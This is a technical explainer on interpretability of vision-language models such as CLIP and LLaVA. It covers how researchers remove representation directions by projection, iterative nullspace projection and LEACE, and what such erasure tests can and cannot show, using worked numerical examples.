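# Interpreting vision-language models by removing directions from their representations, and what such tests can show

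## Representations, directions and the logic of removal

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that processes images and text together. Some VLMs score how well a caption fits a picture, and others write answers to questions about a picture. Both kinds turn their input into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and everything after that is arithmetic on those vectors. Researchers who want to know what some part of a vector does often delete that part, run the rest of the network as before, and measure what changes. The deletion takes a line of code, but the result is harder to interpret, because the same drop in accuracy, or the same lack of one, fits several explanations of where a piece of information is stored and whether the output depends on it.

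### Two kinds of vision-language model

A dual encoder has one network for images and one for text, and both map their inputs into the same vector space. CLIP is the best-known example. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. The image encoder turns a picture into a feature vector, a learned matrix maps that vector into the shared space, and a normalisation step scales the result to length 1. Captions go through the same steps, with the text encoder and a separate learned matrix. The resulting vectors are called embeddings. Training used batches of 32,768 pairs and adjusted both encoders to make each image embedding similar to the embedding of its own caption and dissimilar to those of the other 32,767 captions in the batch.

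"Similar" here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between an image vector $x$ and a text vector $t$:

$$\cos(x,t) = \frac{x \cdot t}{\|x\|\,\|t\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For vectors of length 1, it equals the dot product.

This gives a classifier without further training. The user writes each category into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}.", CLIP embeds the sentences, and the prediction is the category whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity with the image. The procedure is called zero-shot classification because the model is given no labelled examples of the categories. With it, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. Small differences in cosine can have a large effect on the predicted probabilities, because CLIP first multiplies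 the scores by a learned factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100. If a photograph scores 0.31 with "a photo of a red bird" and 0.27 with "a photo of a blue bird", the gap of 0.04 becomes 4 at the cap, which gives red a probability of about 98%. The readout, meaning the computation that turns a representation into the measured result, is here a few dot products.

A generative VLM has a longer readout, consisting of an entire language model. LLaVA, the model from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), has one of the simplest designs. A CLIP image encoder $g$ turns the picture $X_v$ into a grid of feature vectors $Z_v = g(X_v)$, and a learned matrix $W$ converts each of them into a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a vector. The converted image vectors join this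 sequence as visual tokens. Each layer of the language model updates every token's vector using the others, and the model then predicts the answer one token at a time.

According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the more recent Qwen3-VL starts from SigLIP-2, a later dual encoder in the line of CLIP, and compresses each 2 × 2 block of image features into one visual token. It also adds features from three intermediate levels of the image encoder to the first three layers of the language model, so information about an object's colour can reach the answer by more than one route. Such systems still usually take their image encoder from a dual encoder, and SigLIP-2 variants fill the first nine places in the ranking of *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Findings about dual encoders are therefore relevant to generative VLMs, but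 they don't automatically transfer, because LLaVA's language model receives a grid of image features, not the single final embedding in which a researcher may have found a direction.

### Directions and how to remove one

A direction is a vector $v$ of length 1. The component of an input $x$ along it is the dot product $v \cdot x$, a single number. When $v$ points along an axis, this number is one of the stored coordinates.

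One reason to study directions rather than individual coordinates is that CLIP's classifications don't depend on the choice of axes in its embedding space. Applying the same rotation to every image and text embedding would change the coordinates but leave all the dot products, and therefore every classification, the same. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "non-privileged basis" for the basis of such a space. Inside many network layers, however, an operation acts on each coordinate separately, which gives the axes a special status.

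A subspace is the set of all combinations of several directions. To delete one, choose $p$ directions that are mutually perpendicular and of length 1, and make them the columns of a matrix $V$. Then $V^\top x$ lists the components of $x$ along them, $VV^\top x$ is the part of $x$ that lies in the subspace, and subtracting that part leaves

$$Px = (I - VV^\top)\,x$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. $P$ is a projection: applying it twice does the same as applying it once.

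By hand, take $x = (2, 1, 2)$ and a single direction $v = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$, whose length is 1 because $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. The component is $v \cdot x = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2$. The part to remove is $2v = (1.2,\ 1.6,\ 0)$, and what remains is

$$Px = (2, 1, 2) - (1.2,\ 1.6,\ 0) = (0.8,\ -0.6,\ 2)$$

As a check, $v \cdot Px = 0.48 - 0.48 = 0$. The result still has three coordinates, none of them zero, but the projection has removed one degree of freedom because every output lies in the plane perpendicular to $v$. The length has dropped from 3 to $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, and any cosine computed afterwards has the new length in its denominator.

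Removing $v$ from $x$ lowers the zero-shot score, which is the dot product of $x$ with a text vector $t$, by $(v \cdot x)(v \cdot t)$. With $t = (1, 0, 0)$, the reduction is $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$, so the score falls from 2 to 0.8. If either $v \cdot x$ or $v \cdot t$ is zero, the score does not change.

Engineers also prune weights or merge image tokens, but they do it to get the same output with less computation. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, describes how the Gemma 3 model averages 4,096 patch vectors down to 256 visual tokens. Removing a direction as a test saves little or no computation, since the vector above still has three coordinates, but the experimenter learns something whether or not the output changes.

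### Variance, eigenvectors and singular vectors

Which directions should one delete? Much of the work on embeddings starts from variance, the amount by which the component along a direction differs from input to input. Take $n$ embeddings, subtract their average from each, and stack the results as the rows of a table $C$. The covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{C^\top C}{n-1}$$

holds all of this at once, since the variance along any direction $v$ is $v^\top \Sigma v$. An eigenvector of $\Sigma$ is a direction $u$ for which $\Sigma u = \lambda u$, and the number $\lambda$, its eigenvalue, is the variance along it. Take two coordinates that each have variance 2 and tend to rise and fall together, with covariance 1. The eigenvectors are then the two diagonals, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ with variance 3 and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ with variance 1. In general the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction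 of greatest spread, the next is the direction of greatest spread perpendicular to it, and so on down to directions along which the embeddings barely differ. Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026), in *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, argue that the bottom of this list in CLIP and SigLIP is mostly noise. That is a claim about content, and it needs evidence beyond the eigenvalue, which measures spread and nothing else.

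Singular value decomposition (SVD) gives a similar breakdown of any matrix, square or not. It writes $M = A S B^\top$, where the columns $a_i$ of $A$ are perpendicular unit vectors, as are the columns $b_i$ of $B$, and $S$ has non-negative numbers $s_i$, the singular values, on its diagonal. $M$ maps the input direction $b_i$ to the output direction $a_i$, scaled by $s_i$. If $M$ is a table of embeddings with the mean subtracted, one per row, the $b_i$ are the covariance eigenvectors again and $\lambda_i = s_i^2/(n-1)$. If $M$ is a weight matrix, SVD yields candidate directions without a dataset. Grzywaczewski and colleagues also use SVD to compare two subspaces. The singular values of $V_1^\top V_2$ are the cosines of the angles between them, all 1 if the subspaces coincide and all 0 if they are perpendicular.

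### Superposition

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions. A model of photographs presumably distinguishes more than 768 properties, so they probably can't all have directions perpendicular to one another.

The usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a representation is approximately a sum $\sum_j f_j w_j$, where $f_j$ is the value of some feature of the input (such as whether there is a beak) and $w_j$ is that feature's direction. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, also require that some decoder can still recover each feature to within a stated error.

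In their smallest example, one number stores two features. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the stored number is $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means that feature 1 is present, and a negative $h$ means that feature 2 is. The scheme fails only when both occur, which has probability $p^2$ if each occurs independently with probability $p$. This is tiny for rare features. But this decoder treats positive and negative values differently, so it isn't linear. The best linear decoder explains half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A poor score for a linear classifier therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent from the representation.

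Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions arranged in a regular pentagon. *Math for AI safety* (2026) shows the resulting interference. When two neighbouring features are active at once, a reading along the first feature's direction gives 1.31 instead of 1, because directions 72° apart have a dot product of about 0.31.

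Deleting the first feature's direction from that pentagon removes the feature, as intended, but also shortens the other four. Its two neighbours keep 95% of their length, and the two features further away keep only 59%. All four now lie on one line, where a weak signal from one is indistinguishable from a stronger signal from another. If performance falls after the direction for feature 1 is deleted, the drop may well come from damage to feature 3.

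How much of this happens in trained VLMs is less clear. Overlaps can be far smaller in hundreds of dimensions than in two, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones. The nearest evidence for VLMs comes from *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. These are small networks that rewrite each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a learned list. For SigLIP2 the list had 4,096 entries, of which 512 carried about 99% of the total weight. Those 512 were nearly unchanged when the researchers retrained from different random starting points (agreement of 0.92 out of 1), but the full list was not (0.16). This is decent support for a stable core of directions,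 but 4,096 is not a count of what the model stores, since the researchers chose that number.

### Present, used, located

If someone deletes a direction from a VLM's representation and reports that it "encodes colour", the claim could mean at least three things, which need different experiments. An example setup would use photographs of birds, half of them red and half blue, and one site in the network, such as the final image embedding or the visual tokens at layer 10.

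The weakest claim is that colour is *present* at the site. A researcher can test this by training a probe, a small classifier, to predict red or blue from the vectors there, and then trying it on photographs it was not trained on. The probe might score 97%, where guessing would give 50%. The researcher then projects out the direction the probe relies on and trains a new probe on what is left. If the new probe scores 50%, the deletion removed whatever a probe of that type can find. If it scores 97% again, the colour is still present in other directions. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) reports this second result for every case tested.

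Whether the model *uses* the colour is a separate question, which the experimenter tests by setting the probe aside and asking the model, "What colour is the bird?" Suppose the model answers 95% of the questions correctly when intact, 55% after the deletion, and 94% after the same number of random directions are deleted. Its answers to this question then depend on something in the deleted directions, and the random control makes it unlikely that general damage explains the drop.

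Cases of information that is present but unused are not hard to find. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) studied BERT, a language model that predicts words in context. Using BERT's final representations, a probe was 85% accurate at telling whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Deleting the 36 directions involved barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. A probe could also identify coarse parts of speech, such as noun or verb, with 92% accuracy, but deleting their 264 directions cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting 264 random directions lowered it by less than five points. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removal reduced word-prediction accuracy.

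In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in LLaVA-Next, a successor of LLaVA. Probes recovered the object class from the image tokens throughout the language model, but setting all the image tokens to zero at any layer after the twelfth hardly affected the coherence of the model's descriptions. They conclude that the image information has moved into the text tokens by then. However, coherence is a lenient measure, since a fluent description can still name the wrong object.

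The strongest claim is that the colour is located at one site and nowhere else. Experiments at that site alone cannot establish this. Suppose an experimenter runs the model on a photograph of a red bird, but replaces the colour component at that site only with the one from a copy in which the bird is blue. If the answer changes to "blue", the site is enough to determine the answer. To show that the colour is located nowhere else, the experimenter must also make the same swap at every other candidate site, leaving red in place at the original site, and get "red" each time.

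Researchers often don't check whether edits elsewhere in the model would work equally well. Wang and Veitch (2025) made this check in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* Earlier work had identified 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) as the place where truthfulness is encoded. Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at those heads and found it about as effective as retraining the full model to be truthful. But the best edit at 16 randomly chosen heads often worked just as well, and editing a single head was enough for five of the 24 heads they drew at random. An edit's success at one location is poor evidence that a concept is encoded there if edits at many other locations would also have succeeded.

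In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to the bird experiment on real photographs. DeepStack, the design that Qwen3-VL adapts, feeds visual tokens into the language model at its input and again at deeper layers. They recoloured one object, such as a bus, from red to blue and fed in the blue version only at the input or only at the deeper layers. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers changed to blue when only the deeper layers received the blue version, and 5% when only the input did. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, 65–74% changed when only the input received it, and none when only the deeper layers did.

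Either entry alone carries nearly enough information for DeepStack to answer questions about the attributes of objects. When Du and colleagues zeroed either entry with an ordinary, consistent image, the model still scored at least 76.05%, against 79.50% with both intact. The deeper entries prevail when the two disagree, but that doesn't show that colour information is located only there. In normal operation the two never disagree, because both receive the same picture.

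## How directions are chosen and how they are removed

Du and colleagues tested colour by editing the photograph. An experimenter testing a direction instead edits the vectors inside the model, and must choose which direction to delete and what to replace it with. Two reasonable ways of deleting the same property from the same network can lead to different conclusions about which layer relies on it.

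### Where the direction comes from

The stored coordinates are the easiest directions to choose because they require no data. Deleting one is informative only where the axes have a special status, which they lack in CLIP's final embedding.

Computing covariance eigenvectors requires a collection of inputs but no labels. With $n$ inputs, at most $n-1$ eigenvalues are non-zero, so a 768-dimensional embedding needs at least 769 images for all 768 to be non-zero, and far more for the small ones to be accurate. The eigenvectors also depend on which inputs are used. For example, embeddings of portraits vary little along a direction that separates faces from landscapes. Deleting eigenvectors by rank therefore assumes that the variance along a direction in the chosen dataset is related to that direction's function.

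Singular vectors of a weight matrix can be computed from the model alone, without data. Using them assumes that the directions a matrix amplifies are important to the model, although real inputs may rarely have much of a component along them. Naming these vectors takes an extra step because they belong to an inner layer, not the embedding space. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) passes each vector through CLIP's final normalisation and projection matrix, then compares the result with embeddings of concept names. It first subtracts an estimated average image embedding from the projected vectors and an estimated average text embedding from the concept embeddings, so the names, unlike the directions, depend on data statistics.

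Sparse autoencoders learn their directions from large numbers of unlabelled vectors. Papadimitriou and colleagues used 600,000 embeddings from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The autoencoder approximates each vector as a sum, $x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$. An encoder computes the coefficients $z_j$, and the experimenter sets the number of directions $d_j$ and how many coefficients can be nonzero. This assumes that the few directions with nonzero coefficients are enough to represent any input. When Papadimitriou and colleagues varied the proportions of images and text in the training data, the more common modality strongly influenced how many concepts the autoencoder found, though the most-used concepts stayed fairly stable.

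To name a feature from such an autoencoder, someone has to look at the inputs that activate it. SpLiCE, a method that *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) applies to CLIP's text embeddings, avoids this step by using the embeddings of natural-language terms as a fixed list of directions.

In a dual encoder, a text embedding can itself serve as a direction. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) averages CLIP's embeddings of several captions that mention a concept. This method needs no labelled images, but it assumes that the direction for the word "red" is also the direction in which red images differ from other images. That assumption is doubtful unless the experimenter corrects for the modality gap, the separation between image and text embeddings in the shared space.

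Labelled examples allow a more direct approach. The difference-in-means direction is the average vector of one group minus the average of the other:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{red}] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{blue}]$$

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, argues for using the difference in means, $\delta$, when the labels are imperfect or the model relies on a slightly different concept from the experimenter's. Suppose the model measures its own version of redness with a linear score $\beta \cdot x + \alpha$, where $\beta$ is unknown, and that this score predicts the experimenter's labels better than any constant guess. Then $\beta \cdot \delta$ must be positive. If it weren't, red birds would score no higher on average than blue ones, and under the usual loss functions such a score can't predict the labels better than a constant. Moving a vector along $\delta$ therefore always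 changes the model's score in the intended direction, and no other direction has a better worst-case guarantee.

However, the argument is about averages, which can hide how the vectors in each group are distributed. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* that shifting vectors by $\delta$ treats the two groups as having the same shape and differing only in position. In the language models they examined, a single concept could form several clusters. In an extreme case, half the red birds would lie on one side of the blue ones and half on the other, so $\delta$ would be zero even though a nonlinear classifier could easily identify the colour.

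Fitting a probe takes the same labels as computing $\delta$, but the probe's weight vector usually points in a different direction. Suppose $\delta$ points along $v = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$, and across all the birds the three coordinates have variances 3, 8 and 1 and no covariance. A least-squares probe divides each coordinate's mean difference by its variance, so its weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, here $(0.2,\ 0.1,\ 0)$. It gives the second coordinate less weight because it is noisier, even though the averages differ more there. The probe's vector is the best linear way to read the colour, while $\delta$ is the direction in which colour shifts the average, so deleting one does not fully delete the other.

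### What goes in its place

Take the vector $x = (2, 1, 2)$ from the previous section, with $v$ as above and a component $v \cdot x = 2$. Three of the common removal operations are versions of one formula:

$$x' = x - (v \cdot x)\,v + c\,v$$

With $c = 0$, this projects the direction out. With $c = v \cdot \mu$, where $\mu$ is the average vector of the dataset, it replaces the component along $v$ with its mean. With $c = v \cdot y$, it inserts the value from another input $y$. Setting a stored coordinate to zero is the case $c = 0$ where $v$ is a coordinate axis.

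The remaining option is to edit the weights once. If a layer computes $x = Wh + b$ from earlier activations $h$, the experimenter can replace $W$ with $PW$ and the constant term $b$ with $Pb$, where $P = I - vv^\top$, and then run the model normally. Editing only $W$ would leave the component of $b$ along $v$ in place.

The numbers in the table use $\mu = (1,\ 0.5,\ 0)$, which has component 1, and $y = (1, -2, 1)$, which has component −1. The weight edit uses $Wh = (1, 1, 2)$ and $b = (1, 0, 0)$. The last column gives the dot product with the text vector $t = (1, 0, 0)$.

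| Operation | Formula | Result | Component along $v$ | Score with $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $x$ | (2, 1, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Set coordinate 2 to zero | $x - x_2 e_2$ | (2, 0, 2) | 1.2 | 2 |
| Project out | $x - (v\cdot x)v$ | (0.8, −0.6, 2) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Replace with the mean | $x - (v\cdot x)v + (v\cdot\mu)v$ | (1.4, 0.2, 2) | 1 | 1.4 |
| Replace with another input's value | $x - (v\cdot x)v + (v\cdot y)v$ | (0.2, −1.4, 2) | −1 | 0.2 |
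| Edit $W$ only | $PWh + b$ | (1.16, −0.12, 2) | 0.6 | 1.16 |
| Edit $W$ and $b$ | $P(Wh + b)$ | (0.8, −0.6, 2) | 0 | 0.8 |

Zeroing the second coordinate, the one with the largest weight in $v$, leaves 60% of the component and doesn't change the score at all.

Projecting out and inserting the mean differ by the same vector, $(v \cdot \mu)\,v$, for every input. A retrained linear probe can adjust for this constant shift, but CLIP's zero-shot classifier can't. Compared with inserting the mean, projecting out lowers the score of class $k$ by $(v \cdot \mu)(v \cdot t_k)$ on every image, which favours some classes over others. If the average component is far from zero, accuracy can fall for this reason alone, even if the differences between images along $v$ carry no information. Inserting the mean avoids this problem. Inserting another input's value tests more specifically whether the answer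 follows the inserted value.

To remove a sparse autoencoder's feature, the experimenter usually subtracts $z_j d_j$, where the coefficient $z_j$ comes from the encoder and need not equal the dot product $d_j \cdot x$. The subtraction changes nothing where the feature is inactive. Where the feature is active, some of the component along $d_j$ may remain because overlapping features also contribute to it.

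A weight edit is convenient because it needs no further intervention, but it has to cover every component that contributes to the vector. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so editing one layer's matrix removes only that layer's contribution. Side effects are also harder to rule out than the algebra suggests. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) edits the weights of text-to-image models in a way that should leave other concepts unchanged, but still finds small but consistent changes to them. The paper's explanation is that CLIP's text encoder mixes information between tokens. In the prompt "An image of Church", the vector for "Church" also contains information from the surrounding words, so it differs slightly from the isolated concept vector the edit was designed for.

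### Iterative nullspace projection

With labels, an experimenter can aim for more than deleting one direction, and keep deleting until no linear probe finds the property. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, does this as follows:

1. Fit a linear probe with weights $W_0$ that predicts the property from the vectors.
2. Project all the vectors onto the null space of $W_0$, the set of vectors for which $W_0 x = 0$. For a property with two values, this means projecting out the probe's single weight vector. The old probe now gives every input the same answer.
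3. Fit a new probe $W_1$ to the projected vectors.
4. Project onto its null space as well, and repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Keep the combined projection $P$ for use on other inputs.

Each new probe is trained only on what remains after the earlier projections, so its direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and the combined $P$ is itself a projection.

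The bird example shows why one round isn't enough. The first probe's direction, scaled to length 1, is $(2, 1, 0)/\sqrt5$. Projecting it out of the mean-difference direction $v$ leaves $(-0.2,\ 0.4,\ 0)$, whose length is 45% of the original. Red and blue birds still have different averages, so a second probe will do better than chance.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried INLP on GloVe word vectors, using the 7,500 most male-biased and the 7,500 most female-biased words along with neutral ones. A linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy before removal and 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0% after removal. The initial 100% is expected, because the labels came from each word's component along the he–she direction. The 85.0% shows that much of a property can survive in nonlinear form even when the property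 was defined linearly.

Amnesic probing, the method behind the BERT results in the previous section, uses INLP for its deletions. Besides the random-direction control, Elazar and colleagues ran a control that restores the deleted property. They attached a learned 32-number code for the correct label to each edited vector and retrained the word-prediction layer that follows. If performance returns, the missing property is enough to explain the drop; otherwise, the deletion also removed other information.

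Both controls become more important as INLP deletes more. For dependency labels, which mark how one word relates grammatically to another, INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1%, but deleting 738 random directions also lowered it to 12.3%. Supplying the labels restored accuracy only to 73.8%, whereas it recovered fully in the same test for coarse parts of speech. Elazar and colleagues still count dependency labels among the properties that matter for word prediction. This experiment is weak evidence for that, because only 30 dimensions were left and deleting random directions did almost as much damage.

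Other researchers have tried to reduce the damage. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that every projection shortens the vectors, so enough rounds would reduce them to zero. It instead uses the gradients of a nonlinear probe, which doesn't reduce the number of dimensions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) keeps linear projection but needs only one, along $\delta$. On word vectors, this hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

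### LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector. This is why one projection along $\delta$ works. Equal averages are sufficient because, for linear scores and convex losses (which include the usual ones), replacing each vector with its class average cannot raise the expected loss. If the averages are equal, this replacement makes all inputs identical, so a constant score does at least as well.

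Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least in mean squared distance, among all edits consisting of a matrix and a constant. It has an explicit formula and needs no repeated training:

$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2} Q\, \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$$

Reading from the right, this subtracts the mean and rescales the data to have variance 1 in every direction (called whitening). The matrix $Q$ then picks out the part that covaries with the labels, and the last steps undo the rescaling and subtract the result from $x$. With two classes, the formula reduces to

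$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

LEACE thus uses the probe's weights, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, to decide how much to remove, and removes it along the mean difference. In the running example, $x - \mu = (1,\ 0.5,\ 2)$. The weights $(0.2,\ 0.1,\ 0)$ give 0.25 for this vector and 0.2 for $v$, so the amount is $0.25/0.2 = 1.25$, and

$$r(x) = (2, 1, 2) - 1.25\,(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) = (1.25,\ 0,\ 2)$$

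Replacing the component along $v$ with its mean, which gave $(1.4,\ 0.2,\ 2)$, also makes the class averages equal, but its mean squared change over the whole dataset is $v^\top \Sigma v = 6.2$, compared with 5 for LEACE. According to *MidSteer* (2026), deleting a steering vector (a direction researchers usually add to activations to change a model's behaviour) is equivalent to LEACE when the data have zero mean, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations; real embeddings do not meet these conditions.

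The choice between INLP and LEACE can change an experiment's result. When *LEACE* repeated amnesic probing for parts of speech in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360, yet a probe could still do better than guessing afterward. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE had a mild effect until layer 8 and its largest at layer 11. LEACE's much smaller edit is probably the better guide. If so, an experimenter with only the INLP results would have placed BERT's reliance on parts of speech in the wrong half of the network.

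Erasers with the same linear guarantee can also give different results. *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B and measured how well the model then predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The score rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an older method that ignores correlations between coordinates. Deleting random subspaces left it at 0.69. The SAL result alone would have made part-of-speech information seem more than twice as important.

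LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, only the data used for fitting, and only the dataset taken as a whole. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), He, Li and colleagues measured how well classifiers could still detect a property outside the guarantee. They fitted LEACE to image vectors from CLIP, SigLIP and two image-only encoders, using celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling". They scored classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. On the fitting data, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 in every case. The algebra guarantees this score, so it isn't evidence of anything else. On new photographs, linear classifiers averaged 0.538–0.554 and small neural networks 0.863–0.903. The neural network results matter more for removal tests on generative VLMs, because the language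 model that receives the edited vectors is also a nonlinear classifier. If its answers don't change after LEACE, it may still be using the property.

The restriction to the whole dataset causes problems when properties often occur together. In chest radiographs, patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube. He et al. erased the tube from vectors produced by an encoder trained on radiographs. A linear probe's score for collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while a small neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Making the average vectors for "tube" and "no tube" equal had removed part of what linear classifiers use for the diagnosis, but information about the diagnosis remained in the vectors. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier could still detect the tube.

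When the experimenter knows every input's label at the time of removal, an even smaller edit is possible. A second post by EleutherAI derives this edit, which for two classes subtracts $(z - p)\,\delta$, where $z$ is the label, 0 or 1, and $p$ is the share of inputs labelled 1. It preserves all variation within each class. But He and colleagues found that this kind of subtraction made the chest tube easier to detect within diagnosis groups than in unedited vectors, by 0.066–0.142 in AUROC for a small neural network. The overall mean difference $\delta$ includes the part due to the diagnosis, so subtracting it overcorrects among patients with the same diagnosis.

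### Layer, tokens, centring and length

An edit at one layer changes the input to all later layers, so *LEACE* fits its erasers in order when it removes a property at every layer. It edits the first layer, computes the second layer's activations from the edited ones, fits the next eraser to those, and so on. Erasers fitted separately on the intact model may fail to remove the property when used together. If the experimenter edits only one layer, later layers may rebuild the property from whatever information the edit left.

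The choice of token positions matters just as much. He and colleagues took CLIP's vectors from the class token, an extra token whose final vector summarises the picture, but SigLIP's from the output of a pooling step, as each model's design requires. In a generative VLM, the candidates are hundreds of image tokens, the question's tokens, and the last token before the answer. Rajaram and colleagues found evidence that LLaVA-Next moves image information into its text tokens by about the twelfth layer, so deleting a direction from the image tokens at layer 20 could have no effect on an answer that depends on it. Experimenters should also estimate the direction at the positions where they will delete it, because an average over all patches of a bird photograph, for example, mostly represents sky and branches.

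Centring means subtracting the average vector before the projection. Leaving the average out afterwards gives yet another result in the running example, $P(x - \mu) = (0.4,\ -0.3,\ 2)$. Its cosine with $t$ is 0.19, compared with 0.36 for the projection without centring. In a dual encoder, images and texts have different averages, so *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* centres each separately and then rescales to length 1:

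$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu_{\text{img}}}{\|x - \mu_{\text{img}}\|}, \qquad \hat{t} = \frac{t - \mu_{\text{txt}}}{\|t - \mu_{\text{txt}}\|}$$

The text average there comes from the 13,000 most frequent words in COCO captions, and the image average comes from the dataset being studied. These averages may not apply to other data. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), a shift that closed the gap between images and texts on the LAION dataset did not close it on COCO.

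If vectors are rescaled to length 1 after the removal, it matters whether the experimenter edits the image, the text or both. The choice makes no difference to plain dot products, because $P$ satisfies $Px \cdot t = Px \cdot Pt$, but it does affect cosines. With $t = (1, 0, 0)$, the projected text vector has length 0.8, and the cosine is 0.45 if both vectors are edited and 0.36 if only the image is. Rescaling an edited image vector multiplies its score for every class by the same factor, so it doesn't change CLIP's predicted class, but it does change CLIP's confidence and can change how different images rank for one caption. Rescaling the edited text vectors multiplies each class's score by a different factor, which can change the prediction.

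Rescaling can also undo an erasure. Suppose that after LEACE the red birds lie at $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and the blue ones at $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$. Both groups average $(1, 0)$, so no linear classifier does better than a constant guess. After the vectors are scaled to length 1, the first coordinate is 0.71 for every red bird and 0.32 for every blue one, so a linear classifier separates them perfectly. *LEACE* applies its edits immediately after each normalisation step in the language models. In CLIP, an eraser fitted to the vectors before the final scaling does not guarantee erasure in the embeddings that the zero-shot classifier compares.

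## The low-variance dimensions of CLIP and SigLIP

A researcher can delete covariance eigenvectors without first naming a property to look for. In their May 2026 study, Grzywaczewski and colleagues deleted the directions along which the embeddings of six dual encoders vary least. They removed up to 405 of 1,024 dimensions, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. They conclude that these directions hold meaningless noise common to images and text. But much of this pattern would appear whatever the directions encoded, because low-variance directions can have little effect on an image-text score.

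### Dimensional collapse

Contrastive training, the kind used for CLIP, pushes mismatched embeddings apart, which keeps the embeddings from all shrinking to a single point. They can still occupy fewer dimensions than the space has, an effect called dimensional collapse. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) credits Hua and colleagues (2021) with first demonstrating it.

Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, showed that dimensional collapse also happens in contrastive models. They trained SimCLR, an image-only model that learns to match two altered copies of the same picture, and computed the covariance matrix of its 128-dimensional embeddings on ImageNet. Some of the eigenvalues had dropped to zero.

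They derived two possible causes, mainly by studying linear networks. If the alterations change a feature more than it varies between pictures, training shrinks the weights that carry it. With milder alterations, collapse can still occur in networks of two or more layers, because small singular values of the weight matrices grow more slowly than large ones. If the first cause is responsible, the neglected directions contain something that didn't help to match pairs, which in CLIP would be visual detail that captions don't mention. If the second is responsible, the directions started small and stayed small, so their small size doesn't indicate what they contain.

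A direction with zero variance has the same value for every input, so deleting it loses no information about them. But the smallest eigenvalues of CLIP and SigLIP are not zero. Grzywaczewski and colleagues acknowledge that the drop in eigenvalues is less abrupt than in SimCLR, and propose that collapse persists in a different form, in which the neglected dimensions store irrelevant data. They also argue that the drop is not a numerical accident, because the eigenvalues of DINOv2, an image-only model, decline steadily across almost the whole range.

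### What the experiment removed

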